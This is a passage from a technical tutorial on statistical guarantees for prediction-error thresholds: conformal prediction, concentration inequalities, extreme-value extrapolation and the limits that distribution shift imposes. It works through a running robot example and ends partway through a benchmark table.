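The gaps give the exact distribution here too. The first new residual stays within qᵣ with probability r/(n + 1). Wherever it falls, it splits one gap into two. If it fell below the threshold, there are now r + 1 gaps below among n + 2 in total, and the second new residual stays within the threshold with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). After m new residuals, of which k stayed within the threshold, the probability for the next is (r + k)/(n + m + 1). Marques F. multiplies these probabilities and obtains

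P(k of m within qᵣ) = C(m, k) · B(r + k, n + 1 − r + m − k) / B(r, n + 1 − r)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m, and B is the beta function, B(a, b) = (a − 1)!(b − 1)!/(a + b − 1)! for whole numbers. This is the beta-binomial distribution.

The beta-binomial distribution is the right one for testing a threshold on fresh data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that coverage measured on a finite validation set spreads more widely than the beta distribution, and recommends comparing measured coverage with simulated coverage to detect programming errors. If the engineers test the 951st residual on 1,000 further steps, they should expect 50 exceedances with a standard deviation of 9.7. An ordinary binomial calculation, which treats the threshold's true exceedance rate as exactly 5%, would give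 a standard deviation of 6.9. A count of 65 would look suspicious under the binomial calculation but is unremarkable for a correct implementation.

Hult and colleagues use the same counting to get a guarantee for a batch. If the n old and m new residuals are exchangeable, all C(n + m, m) ways of interleaving the two groups are equally likely. They choose the smallest r for which at most a proportion δ of these interleavings put too many new residuals above qᵣ. For the robot, 95% confidence that no more than 5 of the next 100 errors exceed the threshold requires rank 976, compared with 962 for a long-run rate of 5%. For a single new error, the method reduces to the marginal rule and gives rank 951. As m grows without limit, it reduces to the binomial condition and gives rank 962.

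The simplest batch claim is that no new error will exceed the largest old residual. This holds when the largest of all n old and m new residuals is an old one, which has probability n/(n + m). With 1,000 old residuals, the probability is at least 95% for up to 52 new errors. If the largest old residual is 11 cm, the robot's engineers can say with 95% confidence that the prediction will be off by no more than 11 cm on every one of the next 52 independently sampled steps. The claim doesn't cover 52 consecutive steps of one run, because those steps aren't sampled independently.

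In a batch guarantee, the 95% is a probability over the random draw of both the calibration set and the batch, so the guarantee has the same weakness as the marginal one. If the robot will use the same threshold for hundreds of batches, it is better to bound the long-run rate.

Batch guarantees require only exchangeability. Marques F. shows that the beta distribution describes the observed share of covered errors over an endless series under the same assumption, provided it holds for the whole series together with the calibration data. If all the steps come from one randomly chosen day, the result applies only to that day.

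## Turning the threshold into a tail-probability guarantee

Many papers justify an error threshold with a formula instead of a binomial calculation. The formula usually comes from a concentration inequality, which is an upper limit on the probability that an average of independent random quantities lands far from its expected value. For the robot's 1,000 residuals, the best-known formula gives a threshold more than a centimetre higher than the binomial calculation does. Such formulas are still useful because they also cover cases in which the number of exceedances does not follow a binomial distribution.

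### A proof with Hoeffding's inequality

Take n independent quantities B₁, …, Bₙ, each between 0 and 1, and write B̄ for their average. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P( B̄ − E[B̄] ≥ γ ) ≤ exp(−2nγ²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any λ > 0, B̄ exceeds its expected value by γ or more exactly when exp(λn(B̄ − E[B̄])) is at least exp(λnγ). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of exp(λn(B̄ − E[B̄])) divided by exp(λnγ). Because the terms in the average are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8). The resulting bound is exp(n(λ²/8 − λγ)), which is smallest at λ = 4γ, where it equals exp(−2nγ²).

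The threshold depends on all the residuals, so the events "this residual exceeds the threshold" are not independent, and the inequality does not apply to them directly. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi avoids this problem by comparing the threshold with a fixed quantile of the error distribution. Let q be the smallest residual that leaves at most a share a of the calibration residuals above it. The proof bounds the probability that the exceedance rate of q is more than a + γ.

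1. Let q° be the smallest value for which at least a proportion 1 − a − γ of all errors lie at or below it. The engineers do not know q°, but it does not depend on their data.
2. If the exceedance rate of q is more than a + γ, then fewer than 1 − a − γ of all errors lie at or below q. So q is smaller than q°.
3. By the choice of q, a share of at least 1 − a of the calibration residuals lies at or below q, and all of these residuals lie below q°.
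4. Any single residual lies below q° with a probability of at most 1 − a − γ. The observed share of residuals below q° is therefore at least γ higher than its expected value, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of that to exp(−2nγ²).

Setting this probability equal to δ gives

γ = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

so with confidence 1 − δ the exceedance rate is at most a + γ. This is the form of Vovk's 2012 guarantee. For a rate of at most α, Bian and Barber use the stricter level a = α − γ.

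For the robot, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, γ is 3.87 percentage points. To claim a tail probability of at most 5%, we can therefore leave only 5% − 3.87% = 1.13% of the residuals above the threshold. That is 11 residuals, so the threshold has rank 989, compared with rank 962 from the exact binomial calculation.

The formula is so conservative because it has to hold for any quantities between 0 and 1, including fair coin tosses, which have the largest possible variance, 0.25. The 0/1 indicator of an event with a probability of 5% has a variance of only 0.0475.

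### One inequality for all thresholds

Hoeffding's inequality covers a threshold chosen by a rule that the engineers fixed beforehand. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once. Write F(t) for the proportion of all errors at or below t, and Fₙ(t) for the share of the n residuals at or below t. Then

P( the largest gap |Fₙ(t) − F(t)| over all t is at least γ ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nγ²)

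Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. A safety bound needs only the one-sided inequality, because the danger is that Fₙ(t) is too high. The factor 2 then drops out for any δ up to 0.5, which leaves exactly Hoeffding's bound. The guarantee for all thresholds is therefore as tight as Hoeffding's guarantee for one.

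The engineers can use this to choose a threshold after looking at the residuals. With 95% confidence, the true exceedance rate of every possible threshold is at most 3.9 percentage points above the observed share. If 20 of the 1,000 residuals are larger than 5 cm, the exceedance rate of 5 cm is at most 5.9%. This limit is higher than the Clopper–Pearson limit of 2.9% because it allows the engineers to choose 5 cm after seeing the residuals, while the Clopper–Pearson limit requires a threshold fixed in advance.

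The margin of 3.9 points is the same at every threshold, which makes it wider than necessary for large errors. No residual exceeds the largest one, 11 cm, but the inequality still allows an exceedance rate of 3.9% there. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, use a different correction that is tighter for large errors. The number of residuals above a threshold can be anything from 0 to n, so they compute the exact binomial limit for each of these n + 1 counts at the stricter level δ/(n + 1). The limits for all counts then hold together with confidence 1 − δ.

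For the robot, this bounds the tail probability at 4.3% for the 5 cm threshold and 1.0% for the 11 cm threshold. The bound is tighter than the one from the DKW inequality as long as fewer than about 80 of the 1,000 residuals lie above the threshold, which is normally the case for a threshold used as an error bound.

### A bound that adapts to rare exceedances

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. If each Bᵢ has variance v, then

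P( B̄ − E[B̄] ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2v + 2t/3) )

Duchi repeats the four steps above with this inequality in the last one. With L = ln(1/δ), the margin becomes

γ = 4L/(3n) + √( (4L/(3n))² + 2a(1 − a)L/n )

The last term contains a(1 − a), so the margin γ shrinks when the engineers target rarer exceedances. Since γ now depends on a, they must find the largest a that keeps a + γ at or below α. For the robot at α = δ = 0.05, this is a = 3.18%, with a margin of 1.82 percentage points. They can leave 31 residuals above the threshold, which puts it at rank 969.

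The table compares the methods for 1,000 residuals and α = δ = 0.05. The last column is the actual probability, computed from the binomial distribution, that each method's threshold has an exceedance rate above 5%.

| Method | Rank | Residuals above the threshold | Average exceedance rate | Chance that the rate is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 951 | 49 | 5.0% | 48% |
| Exact binomial | 962 | 38 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
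| Bernstein (Duchi's form) | 969 | 31 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Hoeffding, or one-sided DKW | 989 | 11 | 1.2% | less than one in ten billion |
| Two-sided DKW | 993 | 7 | 0.8% | less than one in ten trillion |

All methods except the marginal rule guarantee a chance of at most 5% that the threshold is too low. With Hoeffding's inequality, the actual chance is about four billion times smaller than that, but the robot has to keep a greater distance. The threshold is no more than 4 cm at rank 962 but above 5 cm at rank 989, because 20 residuals are larger than 5 cm. By the exact calculation, the 989th residual's exceedance rate is at most 1.8% with 95% confidence, a much stronger bound than Hoeffding's inequality gives.

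The differences grow when the target is stricter. The next table uses the same 1,000 residuals and δ = 0.05, but with α = 1%. It also lists the smallest calibration set for which each method gives a finite threshold.

| Method | Rank at α = 1% | Average exceedance rate | Fewest residuals, α = 5% | Fewest residuals, α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal rule | 991 | 1.0% | 19 | 99 |
| Exact binomial | 996 | 0.5% | 59 | 299 |
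| Bernstein (Duchi's form) | 999 | 0.2% | 160 | 799 |
| Hoeffding, or one-sided DKW | none | – | 600 | 14,979 |
| Two-sided DKW | none | – | 738 | 18,445 |

With 1,000 residuals, Hoeffding's margin of 3.87 percentage points is larger than the 1% tail probability the engineers want to allow, so the formula gives no threshold. With 15,000 residuals, it sets the threshold at the largest residual, whereas the exact calculation leaves about 130 residuals above the threshold.

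Collecting more data narrows all the margins but hardly changes their ratios. For large calibration sets at 95% confidence, Bernstein's margin is about 1.5 times as wide as the exact one. Hoeffding's is 3.4 times as wide at α = 5% and 7.5 times at α = 1%. Duchi notes that a margin proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n) is the best possible, so only the constant factor in Bernstein's bound can be improved.

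### When the binomial calculation does not apply

For a single threshold and independent residuals, the binomial calculation is enough and no inequality is needed. That calculation counts the residuals that exceed the threshold, giving each the same weight, and some useful claims can't be reduced to such a count.

The loss can take more than two values. Suppose, for example, that the engineers record the share of steps in each of 1,000 independent runs on which the error exceeds 4 cm, a limit they fixed beforehand. Steps within a run depend on each other, but the 1,000 shares are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the shares average 3%, the long-run average is at most 6.9% with 95% confidence.

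The inequality can also bound the mean error if the loss is capped. If the engineers count every error above 20 cm as 20 cm, the residuals still average 1.5 cm. The margin is 20 cm × 0.0387, or 0.8 cm, so the mean capped error is at most 2.3 cm. Without a cap, no such bound is possible, because a very rare, very large error could raise the mean without appearing in the sample.

Residuals that carry unequal weights, as they do after reweighting for a shift in the inputs, also rule out the binomial calculation.

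Thresholds that vary with the input are harder. Duchi studies thresholds of the form h(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_dφ_d(x), where the φ's are d chosen features of the input, such as the type of floor, and a quantile regression on the calibration set fits the θ's. The fitted threshold now depends on the data in d ways, so the proof needs an inequality that holds for all possible θ at once. For d groups of inputs, the exceedance rate within a group G exceeds α by at most a constant times

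√( (α / P(G)) · (d·log n + t) / n ) + (d·log n + t) / (P(G)·n)

where P(G) is the share of inputs in the group, with a probability of at least 1 − 3·log₂(n)·e^(−t). Duchi does not give the constant a value, so the result shows how the error shrinks with more data but does not supply a number for a certificate.

Duchi fitted such thresholds on 10,000 held-out images from CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, using ten random features. He then measured coverage on slices of the test set, each containing the 20% of images with the highest or lowest values of one feature. Coverage varied much less between slices with the fitted thresholds than with a single fixed threshold, but the fitted thresholds covered slightly less than the intended 90% overall. Duchi attributes this to a downward bias that appears to grow with √(d/n) and leaves open how to correct it.

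If the groups do not overlap and the engineers define them beforehand, the binomial calculation works within each group, with δ divided by the number of groups. With two groups, ramp and dry floor, each gets a δ of 0.025, and a 5% bound on the tail probability requires at least 72 residuals per group. If 3% of the robot's steps cross a wet ramp, the calibration set contains only about 30 ramp steps, too few for a separate 5% bound on ramps.

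### Choosing among K models on one calibration set

Dividing δ also solves the selection problem from the engineers' comparison of fifty networks. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. If each of K candidates has a threshold that fails with a probability of at most δ/K, then all K thresholds are valid together with confidence 1 − δ. The engineers may then keep any candidate, including the one with the smallest threshold. Mirasierra and colleagues prove this for the binomial rule, which becomes: choose the smallest rank r for which

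P( Bin(n, α) ≤ n − r ) ≤ δ/K

The correction raises the rank only slightly, because the binomial probability falls steeply with each further rank. For the robot at α = δ = 0.05, the rank rises from 962 to 968 with ten candidates, 971 with fifty, and 976 with a thousand. With a million candidates it is 983, still below the 989 that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single model.

A candidate here includes everything that goes into the score. Mirasierra and colleagues count each pair of a predictor and a model of its spread as one candidate, and suggest keeping the pair whose bounds have the smallest total width over the calibration inputs. The search need not be exhaustive, because the guarantee covers every member of the family, including those that weren't tried.

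The family must be finite, however, and the engineers must fix it before they see the calibration residuals. If they look at the residuals of the fifty networks and then design a fifty-first to correct the worst errors, the bound does not cover the new network, even with K = 51, because it was not in the original family.

The alternative is to select a candidate on one part of the data and calibrate the threshold on the rest. With 500 steps for each, the exact rule leaves 16 of the 500 calibration residuals, or 3.2%, above the threshold, regardless of the number of candidates. Using all 1,000 steps for both purposes leaves 3.2% above it with ten candidates and 2.9% with fifty. The two approaches are therefore about equally good with a moderate number of candidates, and a separate calibration set is better for a large or open-ended search.

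### Guarantees for reachable sets

Control engineers use the same mathematics to certify reachable sets, which contain the states a system can get to within a given time. They estimate the set from data and bound the probability that a new trajectory ends outside the estimate.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, warn against a mistake in such certificates. Suppose a run scores 1 if it ends in an unsafe state and 0 if not, and the threshold is the smaller score from two calibration runs. The calibration-conditional guarantee is then that, with 25% confidence, at most 50% of new scores exceed the threshold. If the true probability of an unsafe run is 60%, this claim is false whenever the threshold is 0. The threshold is 1 only when both calibration runs are unsafe, which happens 36% of the time, and the claim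 is then trivially true because no score can exceed 1. The guarantee therefore meets its 25% confidence level, but only because of cases in which the claim gives no information.

A realistic version uses 1,000 runs and a limit of 5% fixed in advance. If no more than 38 runs are unsafe, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the unsafe rate is at most 5%. That claim is valid, but its limit stays at 5% however few runs are unsafe, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit falls with the count. Coppola and Mazo therefore recommend binomial confidence limits for safety certificates. They also point out that Lin and Bansal, in a 2024 paper, set the level of the conformal guarantee from the observed number of violations, although the theorem requires the level to be fixed in advance.

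Dietrich and colleagues measured how much doing this correctly weakens the guarantee. They simulated a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear spring that can move chaotically, and fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 simulated end states. They then compared two guarantees on fresh samples, both with a δ of one in a billion. The holdout method leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, counts the states outside it and computes the exact binomial limit. The conformal method moves the boundary to the rank that matches this count and divides δ among all possible counts, as described above.

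Over 50 trials with 1,500 fresh states each, the upper bound on the violation probability averaged 2.26% for the holdout method and 2.80% for the conformal method. With 15,000 states, the averages were 0.73% and 0.84%. The sets were almost the same size, with a holdout volume of 19.5 and conformal volumes from 19.1 to 19.7 in the smaller test. So nearly all of the difference between the bounds comes from the correction for choosing the rank after seeing the data.

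Dietrich and colleagues also compared conformal prediction with scenario optimisation, which here discards the k largest scores and uses the largest remaining score as the threshold. With 72,347 samples, both methods gave nearly identical sets. With 1,047 samples, conformal prediction reduced the volume by 3.2 and scenario optimisation by 0.2. They conclude that the holdout method and scenario optimisation are likely preferable for reachability analysis, partly because conformal prediction needs more data.

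The result with 1,047 samples does not support that conclusion, because the two sets had different limits on their violation probability. The conformal set had a target coverage of 95% give or take five points, so its violation probability could be as high as 10%, while the scenario set's limit was 5%. When there is only one threshold to choose, scenario optimisation uses the same binomial sum that determines the rank in the calibration-conditional guarantee. If both methods had used that sum with the same α and δ, they would have discarded the same number of scores. Dietrich and colleagues took their k = 6 from a simpler approximate formula, while the exact sum allows 15.

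### Beyond the largest residual

None of these methods can bound errors much rarer than those in the sample. With 95% confidence, the robot's error exceeds its largest residual at most 0.3% of the time. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 10,000 at the same confidence requires at least 29,956 residuals, even with the largest one as the threshold.

No calculation can avoid this without further assumptions. Suppose a method guarantees, with 95% confidence and for any error distribution, that at most 0.1% of errors exceed some finite bound. If the distribution changes so that 0.2% of steps produce an error above that bound, there is a 13.5% probability that the 1,000 calibration steps contain none of these errors. The data then look the same as before, so the method gives the same kind of bound, which is now wrong. It therefore fails more often than the 5% its stated confidence allows. In *Extrapolation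 in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) make the general point that there is no information in regions without data, so any guarantee there needs additional assumptions.

Extreme-value theory supplies an assumption about the shape of the tail. For a wide class of distributions, the errors above a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

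P( R > u + y, given R > u ) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how fast the tail falls. A positive ξ means a heavy tail that falls like a power of y, ξ = 0 means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that errors have a maximum. If k of the n residuals lie above u, solving for the value that a proportion α of errors exceeds gives

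q = u + (σ/ξ)·[ (k/(nα))^ξ − 1 ]

Suppose 50 of the robot's residuals lie above 3.5 cm and the fit gives σ = 1.4 cm and ξ = 0.1. One error in 10,000 then exceeds about 15.6 cm. But 50 residuals determine ξ only to within about 0.3 in either direction. With the same σ, the 15.6 cm becomes 12 cm if ξ = 0 and 29 cm if ξ = 0.3, and the data can hardly distinguish between these two values of ξ.

Lowering u would include more residuals and make the estimate of ξ more stable, but the approximation is exact only in the limit of high u. Engelke and colleagues describe the choice of k as a trade-off between bias and variance.

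The assumption also requires the largest errors to follow the same pattern as the moderately large ones. The patch of oil that the robot hits once in 10,000 steps violates this. The 1,000 calibration residuals probably include no 40 cm slide, in which case the fitted curve describes only ordinary wheel slip. Its estimate of 15.6 cm would then be too low, and the residuals would give no sign of this.

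*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) applies this extrapolation to a model's residuals. To allow for uncertainty in the fit, it uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile instead of the estimate itself. If the interval is correct, the bound has the marginal guarantee. But the usual intervals are approximations, so the guarantee no longer holds for every distribution and sample size.

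Their simulations used calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and exceedance rates from one in 1,000 down to one in 100,000, with the tail fitted to the largest 5% of the residuals. The plain estimate gave too little coverage with the smaller calibration sets. They recommend the upper end of a profile-likelihood interval, which reached the target on average in nearly every setting. It fell slightly short only at the strictest rate with 10,000 residuals and a neural network as the underlying model. At the same rate with 1,000 residuals, computing the interval ran into numerical trouble in up to 85% of the repetitions, and they suggest a bootstrap interval as a fallback.

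Pasche and colleagues also applied the method to daily forecasts for the river Aare in Bern, with ten years of data for calibration and 38 years for testing. At a target of 99.99%, the ordinary conformal bound was infinite. The extrapolated bound was finite, and the river did not exceed it more often than the target allowed. This is weak evidence that the bound meets the target, since even a correct bound would be exceeded only about 1.4 times in 38 years on average. If the days were independent, a bound exceeded at twice the permitted rate would still have about a 23% chance of being exceeded at most once. Pasche and colleagues left out all data after 1999 because of a major distribution shift.

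The same idea is used in testing language models, where developers try hundreds of prompts before release and users later send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to each test prompt. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest probabilities on a transformed scale and extrapolated it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a likely problem, but not a bound with a stated confidence. The method also assumes the later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

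## What distribution shift does to an unchanged threshold

Suppose the engineers keep the 4 cm threshold when the robot moves to another building. Their claim about the old building remains true. In the new building, the share of errors above 4 cm could be 1% or 60%, and the engineers can't determine it from the 1,000 calibration residuals.

### The step that no longer holds

F(t) is the share of errors at or below t under the old conditions, and G(t) is the share under the new ones. After the shift, errors exceed the unchanged threshold q at a rate of 1 − G(q), but the calibration residuals are a sample from F.

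The ranking argument holds only if the new residual is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 gaps between the old ones. If errors tend to be larger in the new building, the new residual is more likely to land in the upper gaps, and counting gaps no longer gives the probability that it falls below the threshold.

The proof with Hoeffding's inequality compares the threshold with a fixed quantile q° of the error distribution. After the shift, q° can be taken from either the old or the new error distribution. If q° is a quantile of the old errors, the inequality still shows that the threshold is probably not below q°, but a threshold above q° can have a high exceedance rate in the new building. If q° is a quantile of the new errors, a threshold above q° does limit the exceedance rate there, but the inequality cannot show that the threshold is above q°, because the probability that an old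 residual lies below q° is unknown. The exact binomial calculation fails in the same way.

More calibration data from the old building does not help. As the calibration set grows, the threshold converges to a quantile of the old errors, and the exceedance rate converges to the share of new errors above that quantile. The bound in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) also contains a loss that depends on the distance between the two distributions and does not shrink with more data.

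Using more residuals from before the shift can even slightly raise the exceedance rate after it. Suppose the errors are normally distributed around zero and become 1.5 times as large. A threshold at rank 966 of 1,000 residuals is then exceeded about 16% of the time. With 100,000 residuals, a threshold with the same 99% confidence needs a smaller safety margin, so it is lower and is exceeded about 19% of the time after the shift.

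### When errors grow by half

The effect of such a change depends on how strict the original claim was. If a threshold lies z standard deviations from zero, normal errors exceed it in either direction with a probability of 2(1 − Φ(z)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the errors grow by a factor c, the threshold is only z/c of the new standard deviations away, and the rate becomes

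2(1 − Φ(z/c))

For an original rate of 10%, z is 1.645. Dividing by 1.5 gives 1.097, so the new rate is about 27%. The table gives the same calculation for stricter thresholds and two other shapes of the error distribution.

| Rate before the shift | Normal errors | Exponential tail | Tail falling with the cube of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 22% | 34% |
| 5% | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
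| 0.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With normal errors, the rate of errors beyond the threshold rises 2.7-fold if it started at 10%, 8.6-fold at 1% and 28-fold at 0.1%. The shift has the same effect as moving the threshold inwards by a third. Because the normal curve falls ever more steeply further out, this raises the rate by a larger factor when the threshold is high. A rate of one in 10,000, which takes almost 30,000 residuals to support, would grow about 95-fold, so nearly one error in a hundred would exceed the threshold after the shift.

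This pattern depends on the tail of the error distribution. If the probability of a large error falls with the cube of its size, scaling the errors by 1.5 multiplies the rate of exceeding the threshold by 1.5³, or about 3.4, at every level. Heavy tails make the original threshold much higher but its exceedance rate less sensitive to a change of scale.

If every one of the robot's errors grows by exactly half, the engineers don't need to assume anything about the shape of the error distribution. A new error exceeds 4 cm when the corresponding old error would have exceeded 2.67 cm, so they can count the calibration residuals above 2.67 cm. If there are 110, about 11% of new errors will exceed 4 cm. However, the engineers can't determine the factor of 1.5 from the old residuals.

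### A low overall rate can hide a bad region

The exceedance rate can also rise even if no input becomes harder to predict. The overall rate is an average of the rates in different groups of inputs, weighted by how often each group occurs. Only these weights changed when the robot moved to the building with more wet ramps.

If errors exceed the threshold on 5% of all inputs, they could exceed it on every input in a group that makes up 5% of the total, on half of a group that makes up 10%, or on a quarter of a group that makes up 20%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor's predictions of how much a drug will lower blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25. At a clinic for students, almost all of these predictions would be wrong.

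A shift towards easier inputs raises the coverage of an unchanged threshold. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) reports a simulation in which the standard deviation of the error rises from 1 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1. With calibration inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold for 90% coverage was 2.51. On new inputs concentrated nearer 0, the same threshold covered 94.6%, and 2.13 would have been enough for 90%. In the reverse direction, a threshold of 2.13 calibrated on the easier inputs would give about 84% coverage on evenly spread inputs.

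Engineers can look for bad groups in fresh test data from the old conditions, but small groups give noisy results. If they divide 600 test steps into 20 groups of 30, and the true exceedance rate is exactly 5% in each group, there is still a 71% chance that at least one group shows four or more exceedances, a rate of at least 13%. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in the usual diagnostics. One such diagnostic searches slices of the input space for the lowest coverage, and with too little data it exaggerates how much coverage varies.

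They instead propose training a classifier to predict, from the input alone, whether the outcome will fall within the bound. If coverage is the same everywhere, no classifier can do better on held-out data than always predicting the target coverage. Any improvement shows that coverage varies, and its size gives a lower limit on the average deviation from the target. In an illustrative example, Braun and colleagues found that the local coverage of ordinary conformal prediction differed from its target by about 7.6 percentage points on average. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that coverage is uniform, because a better classifier might have detected variation.

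### No useful guarantee for every input

If a guarantee held separately at every input, a change in how often different inputs occur would not break it. But when inputs vary continuously, no method can provide such a guarantee without further assumptions.

Suppose a method guarantees that, at any input and for any distribution, a new error exceeds the bound with a probability of at most 5%. Suppose also that one camera image and others very similar to it form a set so narrow that the robot meets one of them only once in a million steps. A second world is identical to the first, except that the prediction is wrong by 10 m whenever the camera shows one of these images. The chance that 1,000 calibration steps include such an image is only 0.1%, so the data almost always look the same in both worlds and the method returns the same bound. For the guarantee to hold in the second world, the bound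 for this image must be at least 10 m about 95% of the time, so the same must be true in the first world. The argument works for any distance, so the bound must be infinite about 95% of the time.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved results of this kind. In Duchi's version, the bound at almost every input is infinite with probability at least 1 − α. Barber and colleagues point out that a method can meet the guarantee exactly without using the data, by returning every possible value with probability 95% and no values otherwise.

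Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker guarantee, an exceedance rate of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of the inputs. An overall rate of 0.5% is enough, because even if all exceedances fall into one such group, its rate is at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%. For the robot, a 0.5% rate with 99% confidence requires the largest of the 1,000 residuals as the threshold, which raises the bound from 4 cm to 11 cm. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do essentially better if the groups may be any sets of inputs.

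Engineers can do better by naming a limited family of groups in advance, even if the groups overlap. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each sufficiently large group and give each new input the largest threshold of any group it belongs to. This gives useful bounds only when the family is simple relative to the number of residuals. For example, the family of all balls, where a ball is the set of inputs within some distance of a centre, is simple when there are few input variables. With 1,000 residuals and more than about 2,000 input variables (a 50 × 50 pixel camera image has at least 2,500), this family is too complex, and a guarantee that assumes only exchangeability is again no better than the strict overall rate.

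The overall rate does limit how many inputs can be badly covered. If the exceedance rate were above 50% for more than a tenth of the inputs, these inputs alone would push the average above 5%. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, states this for any share s: at least a proportion 1 − s of the inputs have coverage of at least

1 − α/s

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the exceedance rate at a randomly chosen input. With α = 5% and s = 10%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%.

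These coverages are averages over calibration sets. For a single calibration set, Colombo adds Hoeffding's margin, which lowers the guaranteed coverage from 50% to 11% with 1,000 residuals and a δ of 0.05. The binomial rank avoids this loss. If the threshold's true exceedance rate is at most 5%, at most 10% of inputs can have an exceedance rate above 50%. For the robot, this 10% limit holds with the original 99% confidence.

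Colombo also derives a stronger bound for models whose coverage varies little between inputs. On his four data sets, he estimated the variance of the coverage at around 0.01, which would raise the bound from 50% to about 65%, before accounting for the finite calibration set. But his estimate averages over neighbouring inputs, which can hide failures confined to small regions.

The 10% in these bounds is the share of inputs in the old conditions whose errors exceed the threshold. If the new building contains only inputs like those, more than 50% of the errors there can exceed the threshold, even though the relation between input and outcome is the same.

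### Why old data cannot bound errors under an arbitrary shift

Under conditional shift, the impossibility is simpler to prove and does not depend on rare inputs. For any method that computes a threshold from the old residuals, the trained model and unlabelled inputs from the new building, some distance M is large enough that the threshold is below it 99% of the time. Two new buildings could have the same corridors, camera images and commands. In the first, the robot moves as it did before. In the second, a different floor coating makes every prediction wrong by more than M.

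The method receives the same information in both buildings, so it returns a threshold below M 99% of the time in both. In the second building, every error exceeds that threshold. A method can rule out this failure only by returning an infinite bound in both buildings. Randomising the threshold does not help, because its distribution would still be the same in both buildings.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. The set should include the correct label with a stated probability for each class separately. Their construction also uses two worlds with identical old data and identical new inputs.

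Suppose a classifier recognises puddles in bright and dim corridors, and its error score for "puddle" is higher on dim images. In one case, all puddles are in bright corridors, so a low threshold for the puddle label is enough. In another, dim corridors also contain puddles, and the threshold must be higher to include the label on those images. If the method returns "puddle" on dim images often enough to cover the second case, its sets are unnecessarily large in the first. Even unlimited unlabelled images would show how many corridors are dim, but not which of them contain puddles.

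Collecting labelled data from several old buildings would not remove the difficulty either. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) notes that, without assumptions on the source and test distributions, useful prediction sets generally cannot be valid, whether the data come from one source or many. It links this to the impossibility of a guarantee for each input. For example, if covariate shift can concentrate the new inputs in any small region, a method that is valid under every such shift must be valid in every small region.

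Han and colleagues stress that their result concerns unrestricted shifts. If only the frequency of the inputs changes, or if the two distributions can differ only by a known amount, fewer new distributions are compatible with the old data and a guarantee may be possible. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues had earlier studied which assumptions linking the two distributions a learner needs to succeed.

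Known physical limits can also bound the error. If the robot cannot move faster than 2 m/s, it travels at most 40 cm in a fifth of a second, and if the network's predictions respect the same limit, no error can exceed 80 cm. This bound still holds after the floor is recoated, but it is twenty times the 4 cm threshold.

### Seven engineering data sets under increasing shift

The impossibility results describe the worst case. Lawal and colleagues benchmarked twelve methods on seven engineering data sets, testing 95% intervals under three degrees of shift.

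For the case without shift, they split the old data at random. For the soft shift, they assigned each example to the old or new data with a probability that depended on one physical variable, such as temperature. An example one standard deviation below the average had an 82% chance of going into the old data, and an example one standard deviation above it had an 18% chance. The new data therefore lay mostly at the high end, but both sets covered the full range. The turbofan data have no such variable, so for their soft shift the old data included a fifth of the engines with the new fault. For the hard shift, they separated the old data from the new completely, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the factor by which the typical size of the prediction error grew, as the median over the eleven methods that always return an interval.

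| Data set | Predicted quantity | Old data | New data under hard shift | Growth of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Cured up to 28 days | Cured longer | 3.6× |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing up to 25% | Glazing of 40% | 5.6× |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% | 1.4× |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Lower speeds | Higher speeds | 70× |
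| Naval | Wear of a turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24–27 knots | 14× |
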